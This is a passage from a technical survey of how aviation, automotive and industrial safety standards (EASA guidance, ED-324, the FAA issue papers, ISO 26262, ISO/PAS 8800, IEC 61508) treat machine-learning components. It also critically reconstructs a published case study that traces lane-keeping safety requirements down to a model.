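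An auditor can follow this chain from the dusk requirement to the dusk pictures, then to model RD-14 and its results. A change has wider effects here than in the altitude switch. If the operator wants to land at night, the team has to widen the range of light levels, collect night pictures and train again. Retraining may change every weight, so the team must also repeat the daylight tests, although nobody asked for different behaviour in daylight.

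### Choices that the requirements did not dictate

EASA also keeps the rule that developers must report derived requirements to the safety assessors. For example, an engineer might crop the top third of every picture to save computing time, because runways normally appear lower down. But when the aircraft's nose points steeply down, the runway appears higher in the picture and the crop may remove it. Under EASA's objectives, the cropping rule is a derived requirement, so the team must document that the safety assessors received it and that somebody checked its effects.

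This covers the choices engineers make, but not a rule the network learned in training, such as relying on a row of lights to find the runway's edge. The W-shaped process gives engineers more chances to find such a rule by testing, but it does not restore the trace link that would have revealed it.

EASA has limited the first applications of machine learning, partly because there is little experience with the technology and accepted assurance methods are lacking. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not initially accept learned components that contain items at Level A or B, or models that keep learning in service. An applicant also cannot claim a lower assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

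The process has had some use in practice. Cima and colleagues mention successful trials in other aviation applications, and Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives examples including landing guidance, automatic taxiing with Boeing, and the prediction of climb and descent rates. EASA describes its examples as partial applications of its guidelines. They are reasonable evidence that teams can carry out the stages and produce the records, but it would take service experience to establish whether components developed this way fail less often.

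### A draft standard for the learned component

EASA's objectives state what an applicant should show, but manufacturers also want an agreed method for showing it. The committee that produced the 2021 statement of concerns has been writing one, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Like EASA's guidance, it uses a W-shaped process and the idea of learning assurance.

The draft is organised around the learned component, termed the machine-learning constituent. Ordinary system development and safety assessment continue down to this component, where the machine-learning process begins. The existing software and hardware standards, which stay unchanged, then apply to the finished design. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare this new middle layer with aviation's guidance for integrated modular avionics.

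SAE International and EUROCAE allow a machine-learning component to take two forms. Both depend on the idea of an item, which in aviation is a piece of software or hardware that engineers develop under its own standard, such as DO-178C for software.

- The component may be a container of several items. A runway detector could consist of a program that prepares the camera picture, a separate program that runs the network, and a dedicated processor.
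- The component may be part of one item. A small network could sit inside a flight-management program whose other functions are ordinary code.

The container form shows why the standard needs a layer above the items. Suppose the program that prepares the picture shrinks it by a slightly different method from the one used in training. Each program may meet its own requirements while the detector reports the wrong position. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers must integrate the items before they can verify that the implemented model still matches the trained one.

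Issue 1 of the standard covers supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to Level C and the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. If the hazard assessment results in a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard. It also does not cover information security or human factors. The committee plans to add more techniques in a second issue, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

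The standard has taken longer than planned. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited outside comments until mid-September. At that time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A companion report of worked use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so the first users may have to apply the standard without it.

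### EASA's rules in preparation

EASA presents its concept papers as early guidance, not final rules. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). These AI levels describe how work is divided between a person and a system, and they are separate from assurance levels A to E. A Level 1 assistant might still need a high assurance level if, for example, it showed pilots an altitude they couldn't check any other way.

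EASA is preparing formal rules, largely because of the EU's AI Act, a general law that came into force in August 2024. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic law on aviation safety, and EASA has to work out how the Act's requirements for high-risk AI should apply to aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide it into four subtasks. EASA will write a general framework and generic means of compliance, then adapt the rules for the aviation domains named in Article 108 and for others, such as aerodromes. The document lists 17 regulations and frameworks to amend, in areas including aircraft certification, drones, aircrew and air traffic control.

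EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, for comment on 10 November 2025. This notice of proposed amendment contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at AI Levels 1 and 2, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The news site Unmanned Airspace reported at the time that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to each domain. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March. As of 10 September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal, so manufacturers cannot yet see how the rules for certifying an aircraft will incorporate the general specifications.

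EASA's proposed guidance now covers more than its proposed rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules or logic. It also adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent during the operation. The first issue of the draft ED-324 covers neither reinforcement learning nor symbolic AI, and NPA 2025-07 stops at Level 2.

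Projects that cannot wait for the rules can still apply under special conditions, which EASA agrees with individual applicants and bases on the concept papers. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA (2026) summarized its recent AI work for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, listing guidance, proposed rules and research but no approved product. The list is not exhaustive, so EASA may have approved products that do not appear on it.

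### The FAA's route through individual projects

The FAA took up the subject later and began with applications. A research advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency start work on AI assurance. The FAA first released its roadmap in August 2024, according to its slides (FAA, 2024). The roadmap contains principles and plans but no detailed certification rules. Existing methods stay in place unless they are clearly inadequate, and the first uses of AI should be narrow and low-risk. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. The FAA also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility must remain with its designers.

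The FAA wants to keep the overall system of certification but use new kinds of evidence where the old kind does not work. Trung Pham, its chief adviser on machine learning, defended using the existing framework by pointing to aviation's good safety record under it, according to RTCA, the US body that publishes DO-178C. But the FAA also states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

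The agency settles new questions through issue papers, in which it and an applicant record an unusual certification problem and an agreed way to resolve it. In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained model that it expects requirements to cover, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD
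- how large an error to expect in use
- how much statistical confidence there is in the output
- how much the output changes when an input changes
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

Applicants would turn these into specific requirements and provide evidence from the deployed system. For a program that recommends cruising altitudes, the fifth might become a rule that a one-knot change in the wind never moves the recommendation by more than 1,000 feet.

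### The Recommended Cruise Level case

Collins Aerospace took a program of this kind through the issue-paper process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function is the compact network that replaced a slow cruising-altitude algorithm. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry conference that the function was not a new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (quoted in Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

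The function was suitable because a mistake would do little harm. It only gives advice, and the pilot decides whether to follow it, so it received Level D. Collins and the FAA could concentrate on what evidence a neural network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, purpose and operational design domain. The paper also explained where the training data came from, how the company had selected and prepared them, and which tools and settings it had used for training. It included test results to show that the trained model met its accuracy and reliability requirements and the criteria for an advisory function.

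The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, a way for these new forms of evidence to satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements. Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several technical standard orders, the agency's minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment. The network still had to meet the usual assurance requirements, even though it was only one part of a larger program.

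The case is good evidence that a regulator and a manufacturer can fit a learned model into the existing system, but weaker evidence about how much proof the FAA demands. The published accounts come largely from Collins, where Ford and Cofer both work, and Cofer is one of the three authors who describe the case in most detail. These accounts list the kinds of evidence but give no error rates, test-set size or network dimensions. The issue paper also settles how to demonstrate compliance but does not approve a particular piece of equipment.

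### Functions harder than cruise altitude

Three features made the Collins case easier than the applications for which aviation most wants machine learning.

Because the old algorithm still exists, engineers have a reference answer for every flight they can simulate, but they have none for a runway detector. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation, who spoke on the same panel as Ford, said that Joby's automation uses machine learning for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS. Durand thinks the hard part is proving that the training data fully represent the weather, lighting and geometry that the aircraft will meet.

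Level D also exempts the applicant from the objectives for low-level requirements. At Level C, developers must show, among other things, that these requirements comply with the higher-level ones, are accurate and consistent, and are covered by tests. The project in *Runway Sign Classifier* treats its trained networks as the low-level requirements and tests the networks to show that they comply. The FAA may accept that approach, but the Collins agreement did not depend on it.

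A pilot has time to judge a suggested cruising altitude and can ignore a bad one. But a pilot who depends on a runway detector in poor visibility may have only seconds to judge its output, and may not be able to see the runway to check it.

Ford argues that the same principle applies whatever the underlying technology, because engineers verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety. Tests of a frozen network also have the advantage of being repeatable, because the same input always gives the same output. But if the network misreads an unusual view, it will do so on every flight, and repeatability does not help engineers find that view beforehand. Ford's principle works best where engineers can specify and sample the behaviour thoroughly, as Collins could.

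### Standards first or applications first

EASA's approach lets applicants see the likely objectives before they collect any data. A team that learns about a data requirement after training may have to repeat most of the project. The approach also gives all applicants the same objectives, and it suits EASA's position under the AI Act, since the agency has to produce rules for all of aviation and not only for the first companies to apply.

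The danger is that a regulator writes objectives that nobody can meet. For example, EASA asks applicants for a numerical bound on how much worse a model will perform on new data, but acknowledges that the available bounds for large networks are often too loose unless the team has an unreasonable amount of data, though it accepts that teams could obtain other bounds by testing. The FAA's approach would probably expose this problem earlier, because the agency and the applicant have to make each kind of evidence work on a real product. The moderator of the panel that Evans describes, who had spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA, presented this approach as a way for industry to help teach the regulator.

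Working through single projects also gives other applicants limited guidance. The first projects are deliberately chosen to be easy, and an agreement about a cruise-altitude adviser is of limited help to a company with an obstacle detector. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI, so that other applicants can see what to expect.

The two approaches overlap in practice. EASA makes agreements with individual applicants while it prepares its rules, and the FAA supports consensus standards and takes part in the work on ED-324. Both want to begin with frozen models in less critical functions. The most important difference is probably that the FAA would put more weight on evidence from the finished model than ED-324 does. Evidence about the development process and evidence from the finished model make up for each other's weaknesses, because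 a careful process can still produce a model with a dangerous error, and excellent test results can come from a test set that a careless team mixed with its training data.

EASA had hoped to use ED-324 in its rulemaking, but the standard has been delayed. Bezzecchi and colleagues see it as the best chance of a common method for machine learning, much as DO-178C is for ordinary software. Without one, they warn, manufacturers may have to certify the same component twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning off aircraft. AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, fears that regulators who move alone or too quickly will create rules that nobody can reconcile later. It wants each authority to recognise the others' safety findings, under existing agreements if possible. For now, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise manufacturers to build learned components modularly so that they can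 satisfy whichever authority is stricter.

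## Standards for road vehicles and industrial systems

Carmakers apply three standards to learned components, whereas aviation is putting most of its rules for them into one. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, ISO 21448 covers functions that perform inadequately even without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers both problems in AI. Factories and process plants use IEC 61508, the older and more general standard from which ISO 26262 was adapted.

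### Hazards with and without a fault

Under ISO 26262, engineers start from a function of the whole vehicle, which the standard calls an item, and identify the hazards that could arise if it malfunctioned. They rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The engineers then write a top-level requirement, called a safety goal, to address the hazard, and every requirement they derive from that goal inherits its ASIL.

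Like DO-178C, ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development rather than on measured error rates, as Salay and Czarnecki explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). But the error rate is one of the few things engineers can measure about a trained model.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without any malfunction. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) divides the causes into performance limits, such as what a sensor can detect, and gaps in the specification. Either can lead to dangerous behaviour under particular circumstances, known as triggering conditions. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse.

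Suppose a car's camera network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, even though the processor computed correctly and the weights are the ones the engineers tested. Because nothing malfunctioned, the case falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262, with dusk and the dark coat as the triggering condition. ISO 26262 would apply if a memory fault had changed one of the weights and caused the same miss.

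The National Academies describe a real neural network that was meant to tell bears from dogs but treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a network can run without malfunctioning and still mistake a dog in the snow for a bear.

The boundary is less clear when the mistake was made during development. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, count errors in the training set, the learning algorithm and the network's structure as faults. If annotators forgot to label people in dark coats, the car would miss the same pedestrian at dusk, but the cause would be a fault. Engineers cannot tell the two cases apart by watching the car, so a team building a camera function needs both standards. Skoglund and colleagues would apply all three standards to functions with cameras, radar or lidar, but only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to functions without complex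 sensors.

### Early counts of the methods that fit

Before ISO/PAS 8800, researchers checked how much of the first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011, a neural network could satisfy. ISO published a second edition in 2018, and ISO 21448 became a full standard in 2022.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki found 75 software techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, 34 of which are for individual units of software. About 40% of these did not apply to learned models. Boundary-value testing does apply because it involves only inputs and outputs. So does fault injection, since engineers can break connections in a network or change its weights at random. A walk-through, in which reviewers follow the code step by step, would need adapting. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes does not apply to a network. Most of the highly recommended techniques that did apply were for the lower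 Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), which cover less serious risks.

Salay and Czarnecki then made a fuller list of 83 methods and asked what developers lose when they have no complete specification, or when nobody can interpret the implementation. A recommended method counted once and a highly recommended method twice. For each ASIL *a*, the score was

*S*(*a*) = (total weight of the methods still usable) / (total weight of all the methods)

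They averaged the scores over the four ASILs:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems, and the calculation does not cover that case. If a method must be usable under each problem separately, at most 26% of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods remain for the detector. These figures depend on a few researchers' judgement of what "usable" means, and a usable method may still find few faults. For example, structural coverage is usable on the altimeter network described earlier, but a single test achieves that coverage without detecting a wrong weight.

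The two analyses also recommended changes, including programming any function that developers can fully specify and using machine learning only for the rest. Developers can program "detect obstacles within 10 metres" with suitable sensors, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification. Salay and colleagues also advised against end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera pictures directly into steering commands. Such a design has no separate units to assess, and any structure engineers find inside it may change with retraining.

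In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) took the size of the gap from this work and asked what it meant for industry. They reviewed 64 papers, held six workshops with Swedish vehicle companies, and surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017. Twenty-nine respondents said their organisations found machine-learning features particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The survey used a convenience sample, in which 20 respondents worked mainly on cars and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning.

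Engineers at the workshops raised questions that they could not answer from ISO 26262. They did not know what complete test coverage would mean for a network, or whether they could treat a misclassification as a hardware failure and apply the standard's target rates for hardware. A frozen network does not fail at random the way a worn part does, though the numerical targets make the idea tempting. Borg and colleagues concluded that the industry probably needed new standards rather than updates to ISO 26262.

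### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. Engineers use it alongside the other two documents.

ISO/PAS 8800 uses three nested units. An AI model is the part that performs inference on input data, such as a trained network with its weights. An AI component is either a model or a step that processes data before or after a model. An AI system contains one or more AI components and is close to what the aviation drafts call a machine-learning constituent. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the models inside it. ISO 26262 still covers everything else, including an ordinary program that resizes pictures for the network.

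The lifecycle begins in the usual way, with engineers breaking down the vehicle's safety requirements and allocating some of them to the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what the team should use to turn these into AI safety requirements:

- the functional requirements
- the safety requirements allocated to the AI system
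- definitions of the input space, meaning the range of inputs the system may receive
- AI safety properties, such as robustness
- safety analyses of the AI system
- insufficiencies that people discover in operation

The last two do not exist until somebody has designed or used a version of the system, so the team has to expect its requirements to change. Requirements above the AI system can change too. Skoglund and colleagues mention AI systems that cannot meet their requirements because suitable data are hard to find, the model generalises poorly, or the evidence is too weak. The vehicle's engineers may then restrict where the function operates, add a different kind of sensor, or build in redundancy. They need trace links to find the other components that each changed requirement affects.

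*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a shift in focus from the implementation to the data and tools. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the lifecycle includes checks on the quality and coverage of training and test data, monitoring of the AI while it runs, and adaptation based on real-world data. Work on data therefore continues after release, when monitoring is needed to check that the assumptions made during training still hold.

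When a test reveals an error, the team estimates the risk, looks for the root cause in the requirements, the data or the model design, and corrects it. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians on wet roads. If a data requirement called for 2,000 wet-road pictures and the training set has 12, the data are at fault. If no requirement mentioned wet roads, the team has to correct the requirements and then the data. The team can distinguish these cases only if it has linked each failed test to a requirement and each requirement to the relevant data.

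An assessor would therefore expect AI safety requirements, a definition of the input space, data sets with their checks, test results, safety analyses and monitoring records, with links between them. None of these links extends to the model's weights, so Skoglund and colleagues rely on several kinds of testing and on fallback mechanisms.

### A battery estimator with a monitor

Skoglund and colleagues apply the division of work to a model that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. The worst errors are underestimates. If the battery is 95% full and the model estimates 70%, the charger may keep charging it until it overheats and releases gas into the passenger compartment.

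One design adds a conventional monitor to a machine-learning model. The monitor uses voltage and temperature to decide whether to block the model's output. It is simple enough to develop to a high automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) under ISO 26262, while the model gives better estimates in normal use. Engineers call this arrangement a safety cage. Borg and colleagues describe a proposal for cars that goes further, assigning the high ASIL to the cage and developing the complex function under ordinary quality management.

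That works only if the monitor can handle every way the model might fail. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the model. Skoglund and colleagues went through ISO 26262's list of sensor failures and assigned each countermeasure to the monitor or the model. The failures left to the model include estimates that stick at a plausible value, oscillate, or are off by a constant amount. For these they turn to ISO/PAS 8800 and to tests suited to AI, such as feeding the model disturbed sensor readings and comparing its output with the expected behaviour.

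The case shows that a team can divide one function between the two documents. It is also a favourable case, because the monitor can use voltage and temperature as easily obtained evidence that does not depend on the model. A pedestrian detector has no equivalent evidence. The closest substitute may be a programmed obstacle detector, but a car that brakes for every obstacle will also brake for harmless ones, such as a drifting plastic bag.

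### The error rate that developers have to find

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that performance targets for the AI component have already been derived from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, following ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that those two standards do not provide such targets for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves in certain conditions but need a person ready to take over.

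Much is left to the developer, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a carmaker accepts one collision with a pedestrian in 100 million hours of driving. The car meets ten pedestrians an hour and hits one in every thousand that it fails to detect. The detector can then miss at most one pedestrian in a million, since 10 × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup> collisions an hour.

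Engineers usually test a detector on single pictures, but the car may get ten pictures of each pedestrian and need to detect the pedestrian in only one. If the target is to miss at most one pedestrian in a million, and errors in the ten pictures are independent, the detector can miss the pedestrian in 25% of pictures, because 0.25<sup>10</sup> is about one in a million. It can miss only one picture in a million if the errors always occur together, for example because a dark coat makes the pedestrian hard to detect in all ten pictures. The developer has to establish which assumption is closer to the truth and defend it.

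ISO is planning a series to follow the 2024 specification. On 7 October 2026, it registered a project for ISO 8800-1, which will define the vocabulary for the series.

### Industrial systems

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC has not yet published it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

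The new edition sorts AI into software technology classes, as does the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The classification depends mainly on whether existing safety standards are enough. They may be enough for a model of a pump whose temperature follows a well-understood physical law, because engineers can check the model against that law. Engineers have no such law for checking an image network. In the consultation draft of Part 1, IEC applied the standard alone to Class I software, and applied it to Class II software only together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 offered no such route for Class III software, although engineers could still apply a SIL to the hardware running it. The corresponding sentence in the draft of Part 3, on software, also mentioned Class III but left the terms unclear.

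TR 5469 combines the class with a usage level, which reflects how much the AI can ultimately affect the system, and roughly compares the risk of each combination. It covers three uses of AI. The AI can be part of the safety function, as when a camera network stops a robot if a worker comes near. The AI can control a robot that a conventional light curtain stops, so that safety depends mainly on the curtain. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function. For technology that cannot be shown directly to comply with existing standards, the report describes a three-stage approach with acceptance criteria for each stage.

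TR 5469 gives guidance, and TS 22440 will add requirements. DIN, the German standards body, describes Part 1 of TS 22440 in *Artificial intelligence* as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

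The third edition of IEC 61508 moves the traceability requirements from the separate development phases into one table for the whole software lifecycle. It also adds requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems.

The table below compares these documents with the aviation drafts. The aviation drafts limit how critical a learned component may be, whereas the car standards rely more on the design of the surrounding system.

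| Document | Unit assured | Highest assurance level | Main trace links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Vehicle function, down to software units | ASIL D | Hazard to safety goal, requirements, implementation and tests |
| ISO 21448 | Vehicle function without a fault | No levels of its own | Hazardous behaviour to insufficiency and triggering condition |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI system and its models | ASIL of the requirements allocated to it | Vehicle requirements to AI safety requirements, data and tests |
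| IEC 61508, third edition (unpublished) | Electronic safety system and its software | SIL 4, with conditions on AI class | One table of duties for the software lifecycle |
| TR 5469 | Safety function that uses AI, or guards against it | No levels of its own | None required; maps AI lifecycle to IEC 61508 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue (draft) | Machine-learning constituent | Level C | System requirements to the constituent as a whole |
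| EASA concept papers | Learned component within its system | Level C at first | System operating conditions to component ODD; requirements to data |

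## Writing safety requirements for a learned component

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers have to turn the acceptable risk for a whole vehicle into performance targets for a trained model. They do this by writing requirements at three levels. A requirement on the system limits dangerous behaviour, such as leaving the lane. A requirement on the learned component limits errors in the data it sends to the rest of the system, such as the positions of the lane markings. A requirement on the model sets a target that a machine-learning developer can check against labelled data, such as the share of markings the model must find.

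The last two levels are easy to confuse because some components contain little besides the model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) distinguishes them in an example of an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The model processes one camera image at a time. The component also includes ordinary software that collects the model's outputs for 12 images and confirms a sign if at least six are detections. The component can therefore detect a sign that the model misses in several images, so the two need different error limits.

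In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) say that each requirement allocated to a machine-learning component must lead to requirements on the model, the data, or both. They say model requirements should state performance as numbers with tolerances and describe properties of the output, such as its limits. The usual duty to explain derived requirements and report them to the safety assessors still applies.

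### What an ordinary requirement leaves out

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from a conventional requirement for a car: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall send the detected positions to the lane tracker. The requirement follows EARS, a template that gives each requirement a condition and a response. A tester can check that a message arrives, but a detector that places every marking two metres too far left also meets the requirement, because it sends the positions it detected.

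A requirement that a trained model's output be correct is impossible to meet, since the model will be wrong about some pictures. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2021), in *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development*, give a typical requirement for automatic braking: "Unwanted emergency braking shall not occur." They point out that a component can meet its own accuracy requirement and still sometimes miss an object or report one that is not there. The component's requirement therefore has to specify which errors matter, how many are tolerable, and under what conditions.

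Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a sentence structure with a place for each of these. The example in the right-hand column is illustrative, though it uses some of their figures.

| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD where the requirement applies | Highway in sunshine |
| Condition | What must be true at the time | Lane markings are visible |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | Sideways error in the detected positions |
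| Threshold | The largest or smallest acceptable value | At most 0.66 m |
| Input window | The number of inputs over which to judge it | Exceeded for no more than 143 frames in a row |
| Failure probability | How often the component may violate the requirement | Less than 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| Confidence | An allowance for uncertainty in the other figures | 90% |

The input window matters because a car can tolerate one bad frame but not 1.5 seconds of bad frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the confidence element to later work.

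Their structure extends that of FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into logical formulas. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) separately added probabilities to FRET. They apply the probability only to the required response. For example, whenever a runway incursion occurs, the system must detect it with probability above 0.99. If the probability applied to the whole requirement instead, and incursions occurred during one take-off in 1,000, a detector that never works would pass because the other 999 take-offs have nothing to detect.

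The extended language could express 334 of 391 requirements, including all 21 from an aircraft perception system at the aerospace group RTX. One RTX requirement shows why restricted English is useful. The original sentence calls for detection with a probability "greater than 0.99%", while the structured version has 0.9999. Checking that the 21 formulas meant what RTX intended still took about 30 hours of discussion over several months. RTX was generally positive but warned that novices may misunderstand how the tool treats conditions and operating modes.

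### From a lane departure to a single frame

Shahbeigi and colleagues apply their structure to a car that keeps itself in the centre of a highway lane. The car is 1.8 m wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 70 mph) in a lane 3.7 m wide. A trained model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers.

The system requirement is that the car stays inside a safe area of the road, with a failure probability below 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. Two requirements on perception follow from it:

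- The estimate of the car's sideways position may be more than 0.66 m off for at most 143 frames in a row. The chance of breaking this limit must be no more than 4.7 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour.
- When there are no current detections, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.

The case study later converts 0.94 seconds to 94 frames, which implies 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames take 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels about 44 m.

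The learned component must keep its position error within a limit, avoid mistaking debris and scraps of paint for markings, detect the markings that matter for safety, and not go 94 consecutive frames without a detection. The fourth requirement counts frames where the road has no marking as well as frames where the detector misses one, because the tracker has to extrapolate in both cases. Even a perfect detector would violate it on a long stretch of unpainted road, so the requirement depends on an assumption about roads that the engineers need to include in the ODD.

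The chain ends with four requirements on the model. Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, must be at least 0.889. Its recall, the share of real markings it finds, must exceed 0.910. Its precision, the share of reported markings that are real, must exceed 0.995. The mean squared error in the positions of correctly detected markings must be below 0.66 m.

### Checking the 143-frame calculation

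The accuracy figure comes from the chance of 143 wrong frames in a row, which must stay below 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Shahbeigi and colleagues expect errors to persist from one frame to the next, so they assume that the failure probability grows by 5% with each frame. They conclude that the initial probability *p* must be below 0.027. They do not print the equation, but this reconstruction gives the same answer:

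∏<sub>*i*=0…142</sub> (*p* × 1.05<sup>*i*</sup>) = *p*<sup>143</sup> × 1.05<sup>10,153</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, so *p* ≈ 0.027

Each factor should be the probability that a frame is wrong given that all earlier frames in the run were wrong, so it cannot exceed 1. But the factors pass 1 after about 75 frames, and the last is about 27. If the factors stop growing at 1, the same calculation allows *p* to be about 0.24.

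The answer depends almost entirely on how errors in successive frames are related, as these reconstructed limits show:

| Assumption about successive frames | Largest allowed error rate per frame |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.86 |
| Error probability grows by 5% a frame, up to 1 | 0.24 |
| Error probability grows by 5% a frame, without a limit | 0.027 |
| If one frame is wrong, all 143 are wrong | 0.0000000006 |

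The model may be wrong in most frames or in fewer than one in a billion, depending on the assumption. No measurement of a real detector supports the choice of 5%.

For the 94-frame limit, Shahbeigi and colleagues seem to assume instead that frames are independent. They allow up to 79.8% of frames to have no detection, and 0.798<sup>94</sup> is about 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, the probability of 94 such frames in a row if frames are independent. Worn paint and unmarked road usually affect many frames in succession, so independence is at least as doubtful here. Both calculations also cover a single run of frames, whereas the limit in the perception requirement is per hour. At 100 frames a second, a run could begin at any of 360,000 frames in an hour.

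The case study treats the last row of the table as a separate problem. Some inputs, or gaps in the training data, may cause the model to fail every time, and Shahbeigi and colleagues say that developers must eliminate such failures rather than assign them a probability. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, the team must repeat the safety process. Because every failure of a frozen model is reproducible, the team would need a rule for distinguishing a failure that restarts the process from one of the 11% of wrong answers that the accuracy requirement allows.

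### How much of the safety target reaches the model

An error rate of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the model requirement sets the minimum at only 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues justify the lower figure by mitigations elsewhere in the system and by offline validation results, but they present neither, so readers cannot check that the accuracy threshold is enough to meet the safety target.

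The accuracy threshold also has no effect once the model meets the recall and precision thresholds. Suppose a road has 1,000 markings, and the detector finds 910 of them and reports five that do not exist. Its recall and precision are then almost exactly at their thresholds. Counting the 1,000 markings and the five false reports, it is right in 910 of 1,005 cases, an accuracy of 0.905. Any frames in which it correctly reports no marking would raise that figure.

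The recall and precision thresholds also don't guarantee the error rate of 0.027, since over 9% of the same detector's answers are wrong. They would guarantee it only if markings were present in fewer than about 29% of cases, which is unlikely on a highway.

The position requirement has two problems. A squared error is measured in square metres, not metres. If the limit is 0.66 m<sup>2</sup>, a detector that is always 0.8 m off will pass, although the component's limit is 0.66 m. The average can also hide a dangerous run of errors. Suppose a detector is 0.1 m off in 9,800 frames and 2 m off in the next 200. Its mean squared error is about 0.09 m<sup>2</sup>, which is within the limit, but its position error has exceeded 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames.

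The method helps readers find these problems because each link in the case study's trace table points to a paragraph that justifies it. An ordinary matrix would show only that the two requirements are connected. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) had recommended this kind of link, with an argument for why the lower requirement is enough to satisfy the higher one. A reviewer can challenge the 5% growth rate, but would have little to examine if an engineer had written only "accuracy at least 90%".

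The case study does not report testing a model against the requirements. It is evidence that engineers can write a connected chain of requirements from a hazard to a model, but not that a model meeting the final requirements would keep the car in its lane.

### Partial operational domains

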